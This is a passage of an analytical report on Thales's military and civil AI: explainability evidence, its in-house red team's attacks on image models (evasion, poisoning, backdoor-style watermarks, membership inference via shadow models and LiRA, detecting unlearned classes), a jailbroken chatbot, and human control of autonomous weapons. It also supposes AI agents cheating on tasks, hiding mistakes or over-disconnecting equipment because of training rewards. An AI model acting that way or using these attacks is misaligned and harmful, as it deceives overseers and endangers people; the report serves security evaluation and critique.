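But random splits only test a model under its training conditions, and these experiments are far too small to demonstrate the failure probability of 10⁻¹² per flight hour that Sadek says Thales aims for.

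Thales has offered less evidence for its products. Its executives said in Singapore that an AI classifier improves radar identification of drones by 35% and cuts false alarms from birds and urban clutter by 70%. They apparently gave no baseline. If the old radar identified 60% of drones, a 35% improvement could raise that to 81% or 95%, depending on whether the gain is relative or in percentage points. To show that the hybrid design caused the improvement, Thales would have to compare the classifier with the same network trained without the added knowledge.

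### From tables to pictures

Most of Thales's difficult problems involve images, which don't come as tables of named criteria. In *Cutting the Black Box* (2024), Atienza, Bresson and colleagues tried to get such criteria from images using CLIP, a public model that measures how well a word or phrase fits a picture. They scored each picture on a list of concepts such as "trailer" or "beak shape", then trained a tree of Choquet integrals to imitate an existing image classifier. The trained tree shows which concepts count most for each class.

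For trucks, four concepts accounted for about 75% of the decision: delivery branding, truck cab, trailer and heavy-duty tyres. For deer, the main concept was "grazing", which made the researchers doubt that the classifier would recognise a deer on a beach. An engineer could use such a warning to choose which pictures to test next.

The imitation's accuracy varied widely. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was right 91% of the time, against 89% for the original classifier. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, it was right 56% of the time, against 93% for the classifier. The classifier was therefore right and the imitation wrong on at least 37% of the clothing pictures. The researchers thought the explanations still seemed relevant, but they judged this by inspection, without a user test. An explanation taken from a model that often disagrees with the classifier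 may sound plausible without describing how the classifier works.

This is the danger behind the position paper's distinction between explainable and merely persuasive AI. Named concepts can mislead in the same way. Kazmierczak and colleagues found that CLIP's score for "tail" rises for pictures that show only a cat's face, because CLIP mixes up related concepts. An operator might then read that the software had recognised an animal by a tail that isn't in the picture.

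Their remedy is to group such concepts and use the Choquet layers as the classifier itself, so there is no separate imitation whose output could differ from the classifier's. Accuracy was about the same as for rival methods, although it was only 34% with 200 bird species. Engineers can delete an unwanted concept after training. That could help with Sadek's lion example, if someone suspects that the classifier is relying on the savannah and has included it in the list of concepts.

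### Fuzzy rules for helicopter crews

Thales's American business has promoted a different technique, the genetic fuzzy tree, as TrUE AI. Nick Ernest developed it at the University of Cincinnati and at Psibernetix, an Ohio start-up. Defense Daily's *Thales Expands on Psibernetix AI for Smarter Fighter Pilot Training Software* dates Thales's purchase of the company to June 2019, but Thales dates it to 2018. Patrice Caine, Thales's chief executive, told CNBC that transparent AI "can't just be a black box". University of Cincinnati's *CNBC* (2023) connects the interview with Ernest's system.

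In fuzzy logic, a statement can be partly true. A missile launcher might count as "close" to a degree of 0.7, and a helicopter as "exposed" to a degree of 0.4. A rule such as "if the launcher is close and the helicopter is exposed, descend" usually applies at the lower of the two, 0.4, and the software blends the results of all the rules that apply. A genetic algorithm finds good rules by testing many sets in simulation, keeping the best, and combining and altering those to make the next generation.

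The tree keeps the number of rules manageable. With six inputs and three grades for each, such as near, medium and far, a single table needs 3⁶ = 729 rules. If the engineers split the decision into five smaller ones with two inputs each, they need only 5 × 9 = 45, which a person can read in a few minutes.

The toolkit that Thales licenses for building such systems includes software for formal verification, according to its article *AI toolkit for civil and military critical decisions*. Formal verification means proving that a property holds for every input in a given range, for example that the system never orders a helicopter below 30 metres. This is an advantage over testing a sample of inputs. But Ernest overstates it when he says, in another version of the article, that his systems can be verified or certified "whereas other methods cannot". Researchers have proved properties of small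 neural networks for years, and Thales's own position paper lists formal verification as a possible step for machine-learning models.

In *Introducing the Artificial Intelligence Toolkit that makes AI simple for critical decision-making*, Thales says the system outperformed several renowned fighter pilots in a 2016 air-combat simulation for the American military. This is the main performance claim, but it doesn't show how the system would perform in a real helicopter with dust on its sensors. A Thales podcast also discusses how the technology could safely improve the performance of American military helicopter crews, but the podcast's published description mentions no trial with a crew.

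### Do explanations improve decisions?

Sadek wants users to say whether an explanation works for them. That is a sensible start, but users may like an explanation that misleads them, so measuring what they do when the software is wrong is safer.

Suppose software makes 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right. Without explanations, operators accept 80 of the right ones and 5 of the wrong ones, so they decide correctly 85 times. With explanations, they accept 88 of the right ones and 9 of the wrong ones, so they decide correctly 89 times. A study that counted only correct decisions would show an improvement, although operators now accept nearly every wrong recommendation. That might be acceptable in a tool for ordering spare parts, but in a weapon system, accepting four more wrong recommendations could mean four more attacks on the wrong target.

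In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had people judge the tone of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong, and didn't improve how well the person and the AI did together.

Explanations helped in other studies. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (2024), Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues found that factory workers and radiologists did better when the AI marked the suspicious part of an image than when it gave only its verdict. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues had people solve mazes with an AI's help, and found that explanations reduced blind acceptance when they made the AI's answer much easier to check.

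Much of the difference probably comes from how easy each explanation is to check. A mark on an X-ray shows a radiologist where to look. Similarly, Labreuche and Fossier's explanation should be useful to a patrol commander, who can compare the ship's transmitted position with the radar track. A statement that a route won on "balance" is harder to check because it depends on weights that somebody else chose. Even a good explanation may not help a pilot who is flying low and has only five seconds.

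Some research aims to raise trust itself. *Enhancing Trust in Human-AI Interaction Through Explainable Decision Support Systems*, for example, combines fuzzy logic with learning by trial and error. More trust is an improvement only if operators trust the system less than it deserves. Aviation Week's *Thales Bets On Hybrid AI For Future Automation* also raises doubt about whether pilots and air traffic controllers will stay as engaged when they make the final decision but no longer devise the solutions. Operators who haven't worked through the alternatives may find it harder to notice when a convincing explanation is wrong.

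None of these experiments involved soldiers or military pilots, so they can't establish how explanations would affect the operators of Thales's products. Thales is unusually well placed to test this because it builds training simulators for aircraft, tanks and helicopters, in which it could compare crews with and without explanations.

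## The in-house team that attacks Thales's models

Explanations may help an operator catch a model's ordinary mistakes, but they do little to stop an enemy from deliberately fooling the model or extracting secret information from it. Thales's AI Friendly Hackers team attacks AI models, including the company's own, and designs defences. Most of the public evidence of the team's skill comes from a 2023 French defence ministry competition, where it won both tasks, one with a modest score and the other with a perfect score.

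### Four kinds of attack

The team began at ThereSIS, a Thales laboratory at Palaiseau, near Paris, and now belongs to cortAIx. According to Thales' *French MoD challenge*, a November 2023 press release, the company had spent the previous four years learning to test the security of AI models. The conference programme for IP Paris' *Rencontres Cybersécurité et Défense* (2025) lists the computer scientist Katarzyna Kapusta-Dedieu as the team's head.

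Its work covers four main kinds of attack. In *evasion*, an attacker alters an input so that a working model gives the wrong answer. In *poisoning*, an attacker corrupts the training data so that the finished model performs badly or contains a hidden backdoor. *Model theft* means copying a model, or rebuilding it by studying its answers. In *data extraction*, an attacker uses a finished model to find out what was in its training data.

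The team has written software that changes selected pixels in a picture of a tank so that a recognition model classifies it as an ambulance. Thales says in the 2024 position paper that some of the team's attacks fool models from several publishers. An enemy could therefore develop an attack on a public model without obtaining the one in a French aircraft. But changing pixels requires access to the digital image, which an enemy in the field won't usually have. A patch stuck on the tank is more practical, but it has to work from many distances and angles, and in changing light.

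Thales calls the team's tools the BattleBox and divides them into four families:

| Family | Attack | What the tools are for |
|---|---|---|
| BattleBox Training | Poisoning | Keeping backdoors out of the training data |
| BattleBox Evade | Evasion | Countering altered images and manipulated chatbot prompts |
| BattleBox IP | Model theft | Marking a model so that its owner can recognise a copy |
| BattleBox Privacy | Data extraction | Training on confidential data with the help of cryptography |

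In 2023 Thales described the BattleBox as a set of countermeasures. A year later, in a release about detecting fake images, Thales called it a toolbox for assessing how well AI systems resist attack. Both descriptions fit, because the team both attacks and protects models. People who know how an attack works are well placed to stop it, but they are less suited to judging their own defence, since they will probably test it against the attacks they designed it to stop. A second team that hadn't seen the design would be a better judge.

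The team also works on generative AI, and got round the safeguards of a public chatbot before developing a shield against such requests.

In a compendium of its AI products, Thales (2026) lists "adversarial attack-proof" models among its security guidelines. This goes too far. Researchers have made image recognisers harder to fool, but nobody has a general method for making them impossible to fool, which is much of the reason Thales needs this team.

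### Which pictures trained the model?

The DGA, the French defence procurement agency, organised the 2023 competition for its Conference on Artificial Intelligence for Defence (CAID). *AI Friendly Hacker* (Héliou, Thouvenot and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Thales team won. Entrants could submit two answers a month for each task between May and September, and saw an updated ranking after each one. The target was a ResNet50, a common type of image-recognition network, and the pictures came from a public collection of 10,200 aircraft photographs in 70 classes.

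The first task was membership inference, which means working out whether a given example was in a model's training data. Entrants received 1,600 photographs, half of them from the training data, so random guessing would get about 800 right.

This kind of attack is possible because models usually do better on pictures they trained on. The DGA's model correctly classified 96% of its training pictures but only 84% of the others. The team therefore began with a naive rule that labelled a picture "training" if the model classified it correctly and "test" if it didn't. The rule correctly labels 768 of the 800 training pictures, but only 128 of the 800 test pictures, because the model misclassified only 16% of those. In total, it gets 896 of 1,600 pictures right, or 56%. Even so, ten of the 39 submissions from all ten teams did worse.

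To improve on this, the team needed to know how a network responds to a picture it was trained on, compared with one it wasn't. It couldn't learn this from the DGA's model because it didn't know which pictures that model had been trained on. It therefore built *shadow models*, which imitate the target, and chose their training pictures itself so that it knew which ones were in the training set. An attacker can practise on the shadow models and then use the same method on the target.

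The team's first attack was right 66% of the time on a shadow model it had kept aside for testing, but only 56% of the time on the DGA's model, no better than the naive rule. The shadow models imitated the DGA's model poorly, so the team trained new ones without adding altered copies of the pictures. It also varied settings such as the learning rate and the length of training so that at least some would resemble the target.

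It then used a likelihood-ratio test called LiRA, which other researchers had published in 2022. For each photograph, the test looks at a score *s* for how far the model puts the right answer ahead of the best wrong one. The shadow models that trained on the photograph give one bell curve of scores, with mean μ_in and standard deviation σ_in, and those that didn't give another. The test compares how well the target's score fits each curve:

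Λ = N(*s*; μ_in, σ_in) / N(*s*; μ_out, σ_out)

Here N is the height of the bell curve at *s*. If Λ is above 1, the attacker answers "training".

Suppose shadow models that trained on a picture of a Boeing 717 give it an average score of 6, and those that didn't give it an average of 3, both with a standard deviation of 1.5. If the target model gives it 5, Λ is about 1.9. "Training" is nearly twice as likely as "test", but an attacker who guesses "training" will be wrong about a third of the time because the two curves overlap so much. Across all the pictures, this method was right 61% of the time.

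LiRA only needs the model's outputs. The next test, which reached 64%, also used the model's weights, to estimate how much each picture had influenced the model's answers on other pictures of the same class. Pictures the model had trained on should have had more influence. Finally, the team gave the results of both tests to five simple classifiers and took a majority vote, which reached 65% and won.

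| Method | Correct out of 1,600 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 800 | 50% |
| Naive rule | 896 | 56% |
| Likelihood-ratio test | 976 | 61% |
| Influence-based test | 1,024 | 64% |
| Combination | 1,040 | 65% |

The winning score is modest but far too high to be luck, since guessing would rarely give a score more than about 40 away from 800. All the work with shadow models added 144 correct answers to the naive rule's score, and the final vote added only 16, which could be chance. The winning entry was wrong about 560 images, although Thales wrote in its press release that the team "successfully determined which images had been used to create the application".

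An even split between training and test photographs also makes the attack look more useful than it would be in practice. Suppose an intelligence service has 10,000 photographs, of which 100 were used to train a captured model, and its attack is right 65% of the time both for those 100 and for the rest. The attack will correctly flag 65 of the 100 but will also flag 3,465 of the other 9,900, so fewer than 2% of the flagged photographs will have been in the training data.

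However, an average can hide a few pictures about which the attacker is almost certain, and one such picture might be enough to reveal a secret. The likelihood-ratio test gives a confidence score for every answer, so the team could have looked for these pictures, but Héliou and colleagues report only the overall accuracy. The result also comes from a single target model. In a similar contest, Microsoft (2022) trained 600 models for each task, so the outcome depended much less on any one model.

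### Which aircraft had it forgotten?

The second task matters more for defence. According to a conference abstract by Héliou, Morisse and colleagues (2024), the DGA started with a "sovereign" model that could recognise certain sensitive aircraft. It then made an "export" model by removing those classes and training the network further on new ones. Entrants received only the export model's weights and had to identify, from a given set, which classes the sovereign model had learned.

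This tests *machine unlearning*, which means removing the influence of particular data from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Tsiolakis (2025) notes that companies mainly use it to comply with the right to be forgotten in European data-protection law. An army might use it to remove military secrets.

The team first ran pictures of each class through the export model and examined how it represented them internally. They compared these representations with those from two sets of shadow models, one trained on 40 classes and the other on all 70. If the export model represented a class the same way as shadow models that weren't trained on it, the sovereign model probably wasn't trained on it either. This inference was right 70% of the time.

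The team then retaught the export model the missing classes and measured how quickly it learned them. With this step added, its answers were 100% correct.

Relearning speed reveals a forgotten class because the extra training removes less than it seems to. Early layers of a network detect features such as the shape of a nose or the position of an engine, and later layers combine these to name the aircraft. Changing the later layers is often enough to stop the network naming a sensitive aircraft. The early layers can stay nearly the same because they are still useful for other aircraft. If somebody trains the network on the sensitive aircraft again, it learns quickly because it can still detect many of that aircraft's features.

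Some aircraft are easy to learn, so speed alone doesn't show that the sovereign model was trained on a class. If the export model learns a class in two passes through the pictures, while shadow models never trained on it need six, the sovereign model was probably trained on that class. If both need only two passes for another class, that aircraft may simply have an unusual shape.

A perfect score is impressive, but only three teams entered this task, and the collection has only 70 classes. A good unlearning method should produce a model that an attacker can't distinguish from one that never saw the data. The DGA's method failed to do this, but it was a simple one, so the result doesn't show that every method fails.

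The team found out which aircraft the sovereign model had learned, but it didn't recover any photographs. It needed pictures of each candidate aircraft for the attack. The attack can therefore confirm a suspicion that the model learned a particular aircraft, but it can't reveal what an aircraft looks like if the attacker has never seen it.

### Exporting a model trained on secret data

Even a list of the objects a model was trained to recognise can be useful to an enemy. Thales gives the example of a drone that has to recognise its own side's aircraft as friendly. Its developers later remove those aircraft from the model in case someone steals the drone. The same problem arises with foreign equipment. If an army learns that a captured drone could once recognise its newest missile launcher, it knows that the other side has pictures of the launcher and which vehicles most need new camouflage.

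Thales trained the recognition network in its TALIOS targeting pod partly on classified pictures from the French forces, and France exports the Rafale, which carries the pod. Any export version developed from the French network could retain traces of those pictures.

The safest solution is to train the export model from scratch without any secret data, because a model can't leak pictures it wasn't trained on. This costs more, since engineers have to test the new model separately, and the customer may get a worse product.

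In the 2026 compendium, Thales proposes a different framework for reconciling national control of data with exports. Its "secure data-sharing mechanisms" include transfer learning, which means adapting an existing model to a new task. This reveals nothing about French secrets if the model was trained on public data before learning from the customer's pictures. But taking a model trained on French secrets and adapting it to the customer's pictures is close to what the team broke in 2023.

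In its press release, Thales suggests encrypting the model as a defence. Encryption would protect a stored copy, but a drone has to decrypt the model to use it, so the model's secrecy then depends on the drone's hardware. Microsoft notes that attackers may have access to a model's internals because its owner has deployed it on a device in the field. At the same event in 2023, another Thales laboratory presented a way to compromise an embedded AI's decisions using the electromagnetic radiation from its processor. The French cybersecurity agency has accredited that laboratory for security evaluations, but Thales mentions no such accreditation for the Friendly Hackers.

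Cryptography has a similar limit during training. Thales's SaferLearn system lets several organisations train a shared model without showing each other their data. The compendium claims that the design cryptographically prevents anyone from retrieving the private data later. Cryptography can hide the data during training, but the finished model may still behave differently on pictures it trained on, and a membership attack needs only that difference. Preventing such an attack takes a further measure, such as adding carefully chosen noise during training, which usually makes the model somewhat less accurate.

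Thales has continued to work on unlearning since the competition, which led to an internship on the subject and two patent applications. In November 2024, a year after the team had defeated one version of unlearning, the company listed it among the team's countermeasures. The two may be consistent, since people who have broken a weak method may be able to design a stronger one. Tsiolakis examines whether developers could defend models by unlearning the examples most at risk from membership inference. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, from 2026, extends the study of such attacks beyond the deleted data.

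Deleting data can even create a new leak, because someone who has the model from before and after the deletion can compare the two versions. This could easily happen with a military drone if the enemy captures one with the old software and later another with the new.

### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden feature that lets a model's owner recognise a copy. The team and Confiance.ai, the French research programme, developed ways of inserting one. BattleBox IP uses a *trigger set*, a collection of inputs that the owner trains the model to answer in unexpected ways. The owner then gives these inputs to a suspect model and checks whether its answers match.

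Suppose the trigger set has 20 strange pictures, and the owner gives each one an arbitrary label from 40 classes. An unrelated model that answered at random would have a 1 in 40 chance of matching any one label, and about a 1.4 in 100 billion chance of matching at least ten, so even a partial match is strong evidence of copying. Real models don't answer at random, and two unrelated ones may make the same mistake about a strange picture, so the owner should first try the set on other models.

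This is the same technique as a backdoor, except that the owner plants it. *When Federated Learning meets Watermarking* (2023), a survey that Kapusta-Dedieu co-wrote under the name Kapusta, covers several methods of this kind. In a critical system, watermarking is hard to reconcile with Thales's own definition of validity, which requires a system to do what it is supposed to do and nothing else. A watermarked recogniser deliberately gives wrong answers to certain pictures. The risk is small if a camera would never see anything like those pictures, but somebody should test that the watermark hasn't affected the answers to ordinary ones.

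A watermark also doesn't prevent theft. It helps if a competitor sells a copy and Thales can sue, but an enemy who copies a model from a captured drone is unlikely to let Thales test the copy for a watermark.

### An AI agent that defends aircraft

The team's next large public project is AIDA, short for Artificial Intelligence Deployable Agent. According to Thales's *Protecting aircraft with artificial intelligence*, the European Defence Fund is paying for the project, and 28 partners have three and a half years to develop AI agents that respond autonomously or semi-autonomously to protect aircraft systems from cyberattacks. Thales is the technical coordinator and leads work on a prototype for the electronic-warfare equipment of combat aircraft. The Friendly Hackers will attack the agents and define countermeasures.

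An agent that can respond to cyberattacks gives attackers a new target. An enemy could fake a cyberattack to make the agent shut down an aircraft's radar jammer, without having to break into the jammer. The team therefore needs to count needless shutdowns as well as missed attacks. Making the agent quicker to react will usually reduce missed attacks but increase needless shutdowns.

Thales has announced no pass mark for either. It also has a large part in both building and testing the agents, and five of the 28 partners are Thales companies. The others include Norway's defence research institute, which could repeat some of the attacks independently if the partners gave it access.

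### What frontier laboratories also look for

Companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models also have teams that attack their own products, a practice known as red-teaming. Like Thales's team, these teams try to get round a chatbot's safeguards, extract private data or make a model misread an input. But the companies also test for two dangers that don't require anyone to break the model.

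One is a dangerous capability. The testers ask what a model could do for someone with bad intentions, even if it works exactly as designed. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported such a test of two OpenAI models. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) describes how they beat the hardest simulated computer network the institute had built. The Euronews headline was *OpenAI models crack UK's toughest hacking test in five hours* (2026). The institute had turned off the models' safeguards, and nobody was defending the network.

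The Friendly Hackers have no reason to run this test on a neural network that recognises tanks, because it can't hack anything. They do have reason to run it on the language models in newer products, such as the HexaForce command system, whose customers can choose their own model. If that model is good at hacking, an enemy who takes control of it could use it to attack a military network from the inside.

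So far, Thales seems to treat such capabilities mainly as something that outside attackers have. In October 2026 Thales (2026) announced a framework to protect organisations from attacks that use frontier models, and argued that defenders must now work at machine speed. It also sells AI Security Fabric, a product for securing applications built on language models and agents. SpaceDaily reports that Thales planned to add protection against data leaks in 2026. These products may well be useful, but a customer can't learn from them what the model in its own command system can do.

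The other danger is misaligned behaviour, where a model does something its developers and users don't want even though nobody has attacked it. For example, it might cheat on a task to get a better score or hide a mistake. Testers look for this by giving the model a realistic job and an opportunity to misbehave, and watching what it does.

Thales's published lists of threats hardly cover this. *AI Cybersecurity & Secure AI Integration*, which advertises a Thales service for outside customers, names six threats. Two of them, leaks of confidential data and insecure code, can occur without an attacker, but neither involves a system that pursues the wrong goal. In the terms of Thales's June 2026 paper, the Friendly Hackers work on AI security rather than AI safety.

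This narrower remit is sensible for most of what Thales sells, such as sonar classifiers, but AIDA is a good reason to widen it. If developers reward an agent in training for every attack it stops, it may learn to disconnect equipment at the slightest doubt. The team could detect this by leaving the agent alone for a long simulated flight and recording what it does. Another group at Thales may already run such tests, but the company's descriptions of the Friendly Hackers mention only attacks and countermeasures.

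### Does Thales publish the results?

Thales publishes a fair amount about the team's methods but very little about what the team finds in Thales's own products. The CAID slides are unusually open, including the failed first attempt and enough detail for other researchers to try something similar. But they concern a model that the DGA built from public photographs, and the chatbot belonged to another company.

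Thales writes in the compendium that the BattleBox "has already secured several AIs" and applies to all its products that use AI. It names no product that the team has successfully attacked and gives no attack success rates from before and after a fix. Even the November 2024 release on detecting fake images, a subject with few military secrets, describes three detection methods but not how many fakes they catch.

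Some of this has to stay secret, like the DGA's test evidence, because an enemy could use it to hide from a sensor. Software companies often publish a weakness once they have fixed it. That is harder with a neural network, because a fix for one pattern may leave similar patterns that still fool it.

Thales could still publish totals, such as how many products the team attacked in a year, how many had a serious weakness, and how many of those Thales fixed before delivery. For civil products such as passport gates, it could also let an outside laboratory publish success rates for named types of attack, much as it already lets NIST test its biometric algorithms.

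## Human control and lethal force

Thales promises that people will stay in control of its AI, and its chief executive has publicly rejected "killer robots". The company's written commitments are looser than his remark, because they leave room for decisions that must be made too quickly for human analysis. Such decisions are common in air defence, one of Thales's main businesses.

### What Thales has ruled out

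Chief executive Patrice Caine set out the company's position in an opinion piece in October 2017, shortly after researchers and entrepreneurs had warned about autonomous weapons in an open letter. According to Thales, he encouraged political debate about military AI but called for moderation because the technology was immature. He wrote that people must be able to take "conscious actions at every decisive moment".

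He was blunter in January 2019, when he told journalists in Montreal, "It's not that difficult to say no to killer robots," and added that the discussion had gone on too long. Slijper (2019) quotes him in *Slippery Slope*, a survey of the arms industry for PAX, a Dutch peace organisation that campaigns against lethal autonomous weapons. PAX defines such weapons as those that can select and attack individual targets without meaningful human control.

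PAX chose 50 arms producers for the size of their military sales or the relevance of their products, and sent each a short questionnaire. It then considered whether each company was developing technology relevant to lethal autonomous weapons, whether it was working on increasingly autonomous weapons, and whether it had committed not to contribute to lethal autonomous weapons. Eleven companies responded, and eight answered the questions. PAX rated four companies as "best practice", 16 as "medium concern" and 30 as "high concern".

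Thales replied to PAX's survey but did not repeat Caine's refusal. It wrote that it was working on TrUE AI, "where humans always remain in control", and preparing an ethics charter. Slijper found this less clear than the positions of the four best companies, though he also reports that Thales confirmed it was not researching, developing or producing lethal autonomous weapons or their key components. PAX puts a company in the medium group if it works on relevant technology and explains how people stay in control, which best describes Thales's reply. EWDN's *AI arms race is starting* reports that PAX had earlier cited Thales as an example when calling on companies to rule out any contribution to such weapons, so the survey reply was somewhat weaker than Thales's previous position.

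QinetiQ, a British company among the best four, prohibits the development of "any system capable of firing a weapon without human intervention". An engineer can check a design against that rule. Thales's wording is much harder to check, because "in control" could mean that a person approves every shot or only that a person switched the system on earlier that day.

The Thales products that Slijper lists are a surveillance drone, an uncrewed boat, small mine-hunting robots and a control centre for uncrewed vessels, none of which chooses people to attack. The closest link he reports is an agreement for Thales in Britain to help find European business for the Hero, an Israeli loitering munition, which circles over an area until it has a target and then crashes into it. The Hero's maker says that a person stays in the loop throughout.

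Thales's *Supporting human rights and fundamental freedoms* also lists weapons the company will not make. The list includes chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, anti-personnel mines, cluster munitions and equipment containing white phosphorus, but not autonomous weapons.

Thales bases the list mainly on European Union disclosure rules for investors, which don't count autonomous weapons as "controversial", and this is an innocent explanation for the omission. But Thales added white phosphorus on its own initiative because of the controversy about it. It made that commitment in 2019 and had stopped all production, sales and deliveries by 30 June 2022. It could do the same for autonomous weapons, but it would first have to define them. That is harder because autonomy comes in degrees, whereas a laboratory test can show whether a shell contains white phosphorus.

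### The autonomy scale

Thales's 2024 position paper describes those degrees with a scale borrowed from NHTSA, the American road-safety agency. The scale ranks cars from level 0 to level 4, and Thales applies it to all critical systems. The air-defence examples below are illustrative and don't come from Thales.

| Level | What the car does | A possible air-defence equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns the driver but never acts | Marks an aircraft as possibly hostile |
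| 1 | Performs simple actions, such as holding a speed, which the driver can override | Keeps a radar pointed at the aircraft |
| 2 | Performs some manoeuvres on request, such as parking, while the driver stays ready to take over | Aims a launcher on command |
| 3 | Performs most manoeuvres on request, under conditions the driver can't change | Engages missiles in a set zone after an operator turns this mode on |
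| 4 | Performs every manoeuvre without supervision | Finds, chooses and engages targets by itself |

NHTSA replaced this scale with a six-level one in 2016, but the number of levels matters less than Thales's argument that drivers control the level of autonomy because they can switch the autonomous features on or off at any time.

That argument is weaker for weapons. The person who can switch off a car's autopilot is usually in the car and has a strong reason to do so if something looks wrong, whereas the operator of a missile battery may be safe in a command post while the people at risk from a mistake are in an airliner. Switching off the battery also doesn't stop a missile already in flight, unless the missile has an abort function. An operator can't switch off a drone while the enemy is jamming its radio link, which is when an autonomous drone is most useful.

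Thales also writes that at levels 0 to 2 the AI isn't responsible for any incident, because it only assists the driver. This seems to leave open whether the AI is responsible at levels 3 and 4. An AI can't be responsible for what a weapon does, since nobody can put software on trial for a war crime. Somebody in the chain of command has to answer for what a level 4 system does, and that person needs to know they are responsible before the system goes into service.

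### The adaptability scale

The second scale is Thales's own and covers how far a system can change once it is in service. It ignores any learning during design and training. Suppose a system receives an input *x* and produces an output *y* from a set of possible outputs *Y*. At time *t*, it produces each output with probability P_t(*y* | *x*). The four levels are then:

- **Level 0, no adaptability:** P stays the same throughout service. The output may still involve chance, but the odds never change.
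- **Level 1, deterministic learning:** *Y* is known and finite, and each input leads to one definite output, but learning can change which one.
- **Level 2, stochastic learning:** *Y* is known and finite, and learning can change the probability of each output.
- **Level 3, evolution:** the system can add new outputs to *Y* or even change its own structure.

A radar classifier might have three labels: bird, drone and helicopter. At level 0, it gives the same echo the same label all year. At level 1, it may learn during service that echoes it used to label as birds are drones. At level 2, it might raise the probability of "drone" for such an echo from 40% to 80%. At level 3, it could create a fourth label, "decoy", that no engineer had tested.

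The scale is mainly useful for showing that earlier test results become less useful as a system's level rises. But a higher level doesn't always mean more danger. A fire-control system with only two outputs, "hold" and "fire", would be at level 1 even if it could learn to fire at airliners, while a music player that invents new playlists would be at level 3. The scale therefore has to be used with a hazard analysis, which Thales already requires.

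Thales also distinguishes between systems that learn continuously in service and systems that change only between periods of service. Engineers can test and requalify the second kind before it goes back into use. The distinction is sensible and probably more important than the four levels, but Thales does not forbid continuous learning in weapons. In its June 2026 compendium of AI products, Thales (2026) advertises "continuous learning" that also adapts to how operators use the system, and a maritime patrol radar that improves by learning over time. Neither description makes clear whether the learning happens during missions or between them.

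### Three products on the scales

The compendium doesn't give levels for individual products, but its descriptions suggest roughly where they would fall.

| Product | What the AI does | Autonomy | Adaptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air-defence radar classifier | Separates drones from birds, pedestrians and other slow objects | 0 | 0 between updates |
| Drone and robot fleet | Finds targets, shares out tasks and replans routes | 3 for movement | 0, unless the machines learn during a mission |
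| Missile-defence optimisers | Assign sensors and weapons to incoming threats | 3 for sharing out tasks | 0, unless they learn during an attack |

The radar classifier is the simplest case because it labels an object and leaves the response to somebody else. Thales can update the radars remotely, so the adaptability score of zero holds only if engineers test every update first. The autonomy score of zero can also mislead. If the label goes straight to a weapon that fires at anything marked "drone", an advisory component in practice determines the target.

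Thales's drone fleet won a French defence ministry competition in which three operators ran nineteen drones and robots. The AI detects targets, estimates what the enemy intends, sets priorities and resolves conflicts between routes. When the force has to reorganise, "autonomy contracts" let the machines make decentralised decisions. Thales says these contracts guarantee that the machines will act only within the rules and missions that commanders have set.

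How much a contract can guarantee depends on the rule. Software can enforce "stay west of the river" by comparing a drone's position with a line on a map, and "return by 18:00" by checking a clock. For "follow only tanks", it can restrict the drone to objects that its neural network labels as tanks, but it can't ensure that the labels are correct, so the drone may still follow a tractor. Thales doesn't say whether a contract may include permission to fire.

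Thales's drone-swarm announcement is also vague about which decisions humans make. According to Theatrum Belli's *Thales démontre sa capacité à déployer des essaims de drones*, operators remain in charge of "the most critical decisions". These presumably include the decision to fire, but may not include choosing which of two vehicles to follow, although that choice can determine which one an aircraft later attacks.

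The missile-defence optimisers are software that decides which radar should watch which threat and which launcher is best placed to stop it. They coordinate hundreds of tasks in less than a second, and some in under 100 milliseconds. Thales compares them to a chameleon because they adapt their tactics in real time. An optimiser can do this without learning, by recalculating the best plan whenever a new missile appears, just as a satnav changes its route in traffic without changing how it calculates routes.

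The compendium mentions running these systems in *mode autonome*, which in context probably means that a battery can work alone instead of as part of a network, although the phrase looks alarming in English. Thales also says the optimisers assist operators. They are still at the laboratory and digital-model stage, with a full-scale European demonstration due in 2028.

### Decisions faster than human analysis

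In the position paper, Thales holds that people keep control of their actions and full responsibility for them when AI assists their decisions. It adds that some decisions must be made faster than a person can analyse them. Its only example is a self-driving car, which can't ask a passenger for permission before an emergency stop. Elsewhere in the paper, Thales accepts partial delegation of critical functions "under controlled conditions" and writes that people can keep control before and during operation "when necessary".

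Few people would object to a car braking by itself in an emergency, since a mistaken stop usually causes a jolt or a dented bumper. A mistaken missile launch can kill everyone aboard an aircraft, so the car example supports a much narrower exception to human control than the general wording allows.

Operators of PARADE, the anti-drone system that has protected sports events in France since 2024, can have little time to decide. Thales calculates that a drone 2,000 metres away, flying at 20 metres per second, arrives in 100 seconds. An operator can look at a picture and decide in that time. If ten drones arrive together, the operator has ten seconds for each, or five if they fly twice as fast. The AI in PARADE classifies the drones, assesses the threat, assigns responses, guides the interceptors and checks that they have destroyed the target.

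Intercepting small drones is probably the easiest military case for the exception. They have nobody on board, so a mistaken interception will usually destroy only a machine, although debris over a crowded stadium is dangerous. Missile defence is harder because the crew has less time and the object on the screen may turn out to be a friendly jet. If radar first detects a missile 40 kilometres away, flying at 1,000 metres per second, the crew has at most 40 seconds.

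Most of the hundreds of tasks that an optimiser performs in a second, such as pointing a radar, don't need human approval. Perhaps one or two are decisions to launch, and an operator could still approve those if there are a few seconds to do so. Thales could therefore automate nearly all the other tasks and leave launch decisions to a human in all but the fastest attacks.

The hardest cases are attacks on targets that appear only briefly. Slijper quotes the Israeli manufacturer of the Mini Harpy, a loitering munition, describing enemies that "blink" for a few seconds at a time. The manufacturer says its weapon waits in the air for the target to appear and destroys it within seconds. A rocket launcher that leaves its shelter, fires and hides again may well be too fast for human analysis. As worded, Thales's exception could cover a weapon that searches for such launchers, even though its owner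 would have had hours to decide whether to send it.

A better exception would cover only defence against munitions already on their way. A person would decide beforehand where, for how long and at what kind of object the system may fire, and would be able to stop it. Ship crews already use rapid-fire guns in roughly this way against incoming missiles. When Thales revised its charter in October 2025 to allow for systems that act too fast for a person to intervene in real time, it could have added limits like these.

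### Flying, sensing and firing

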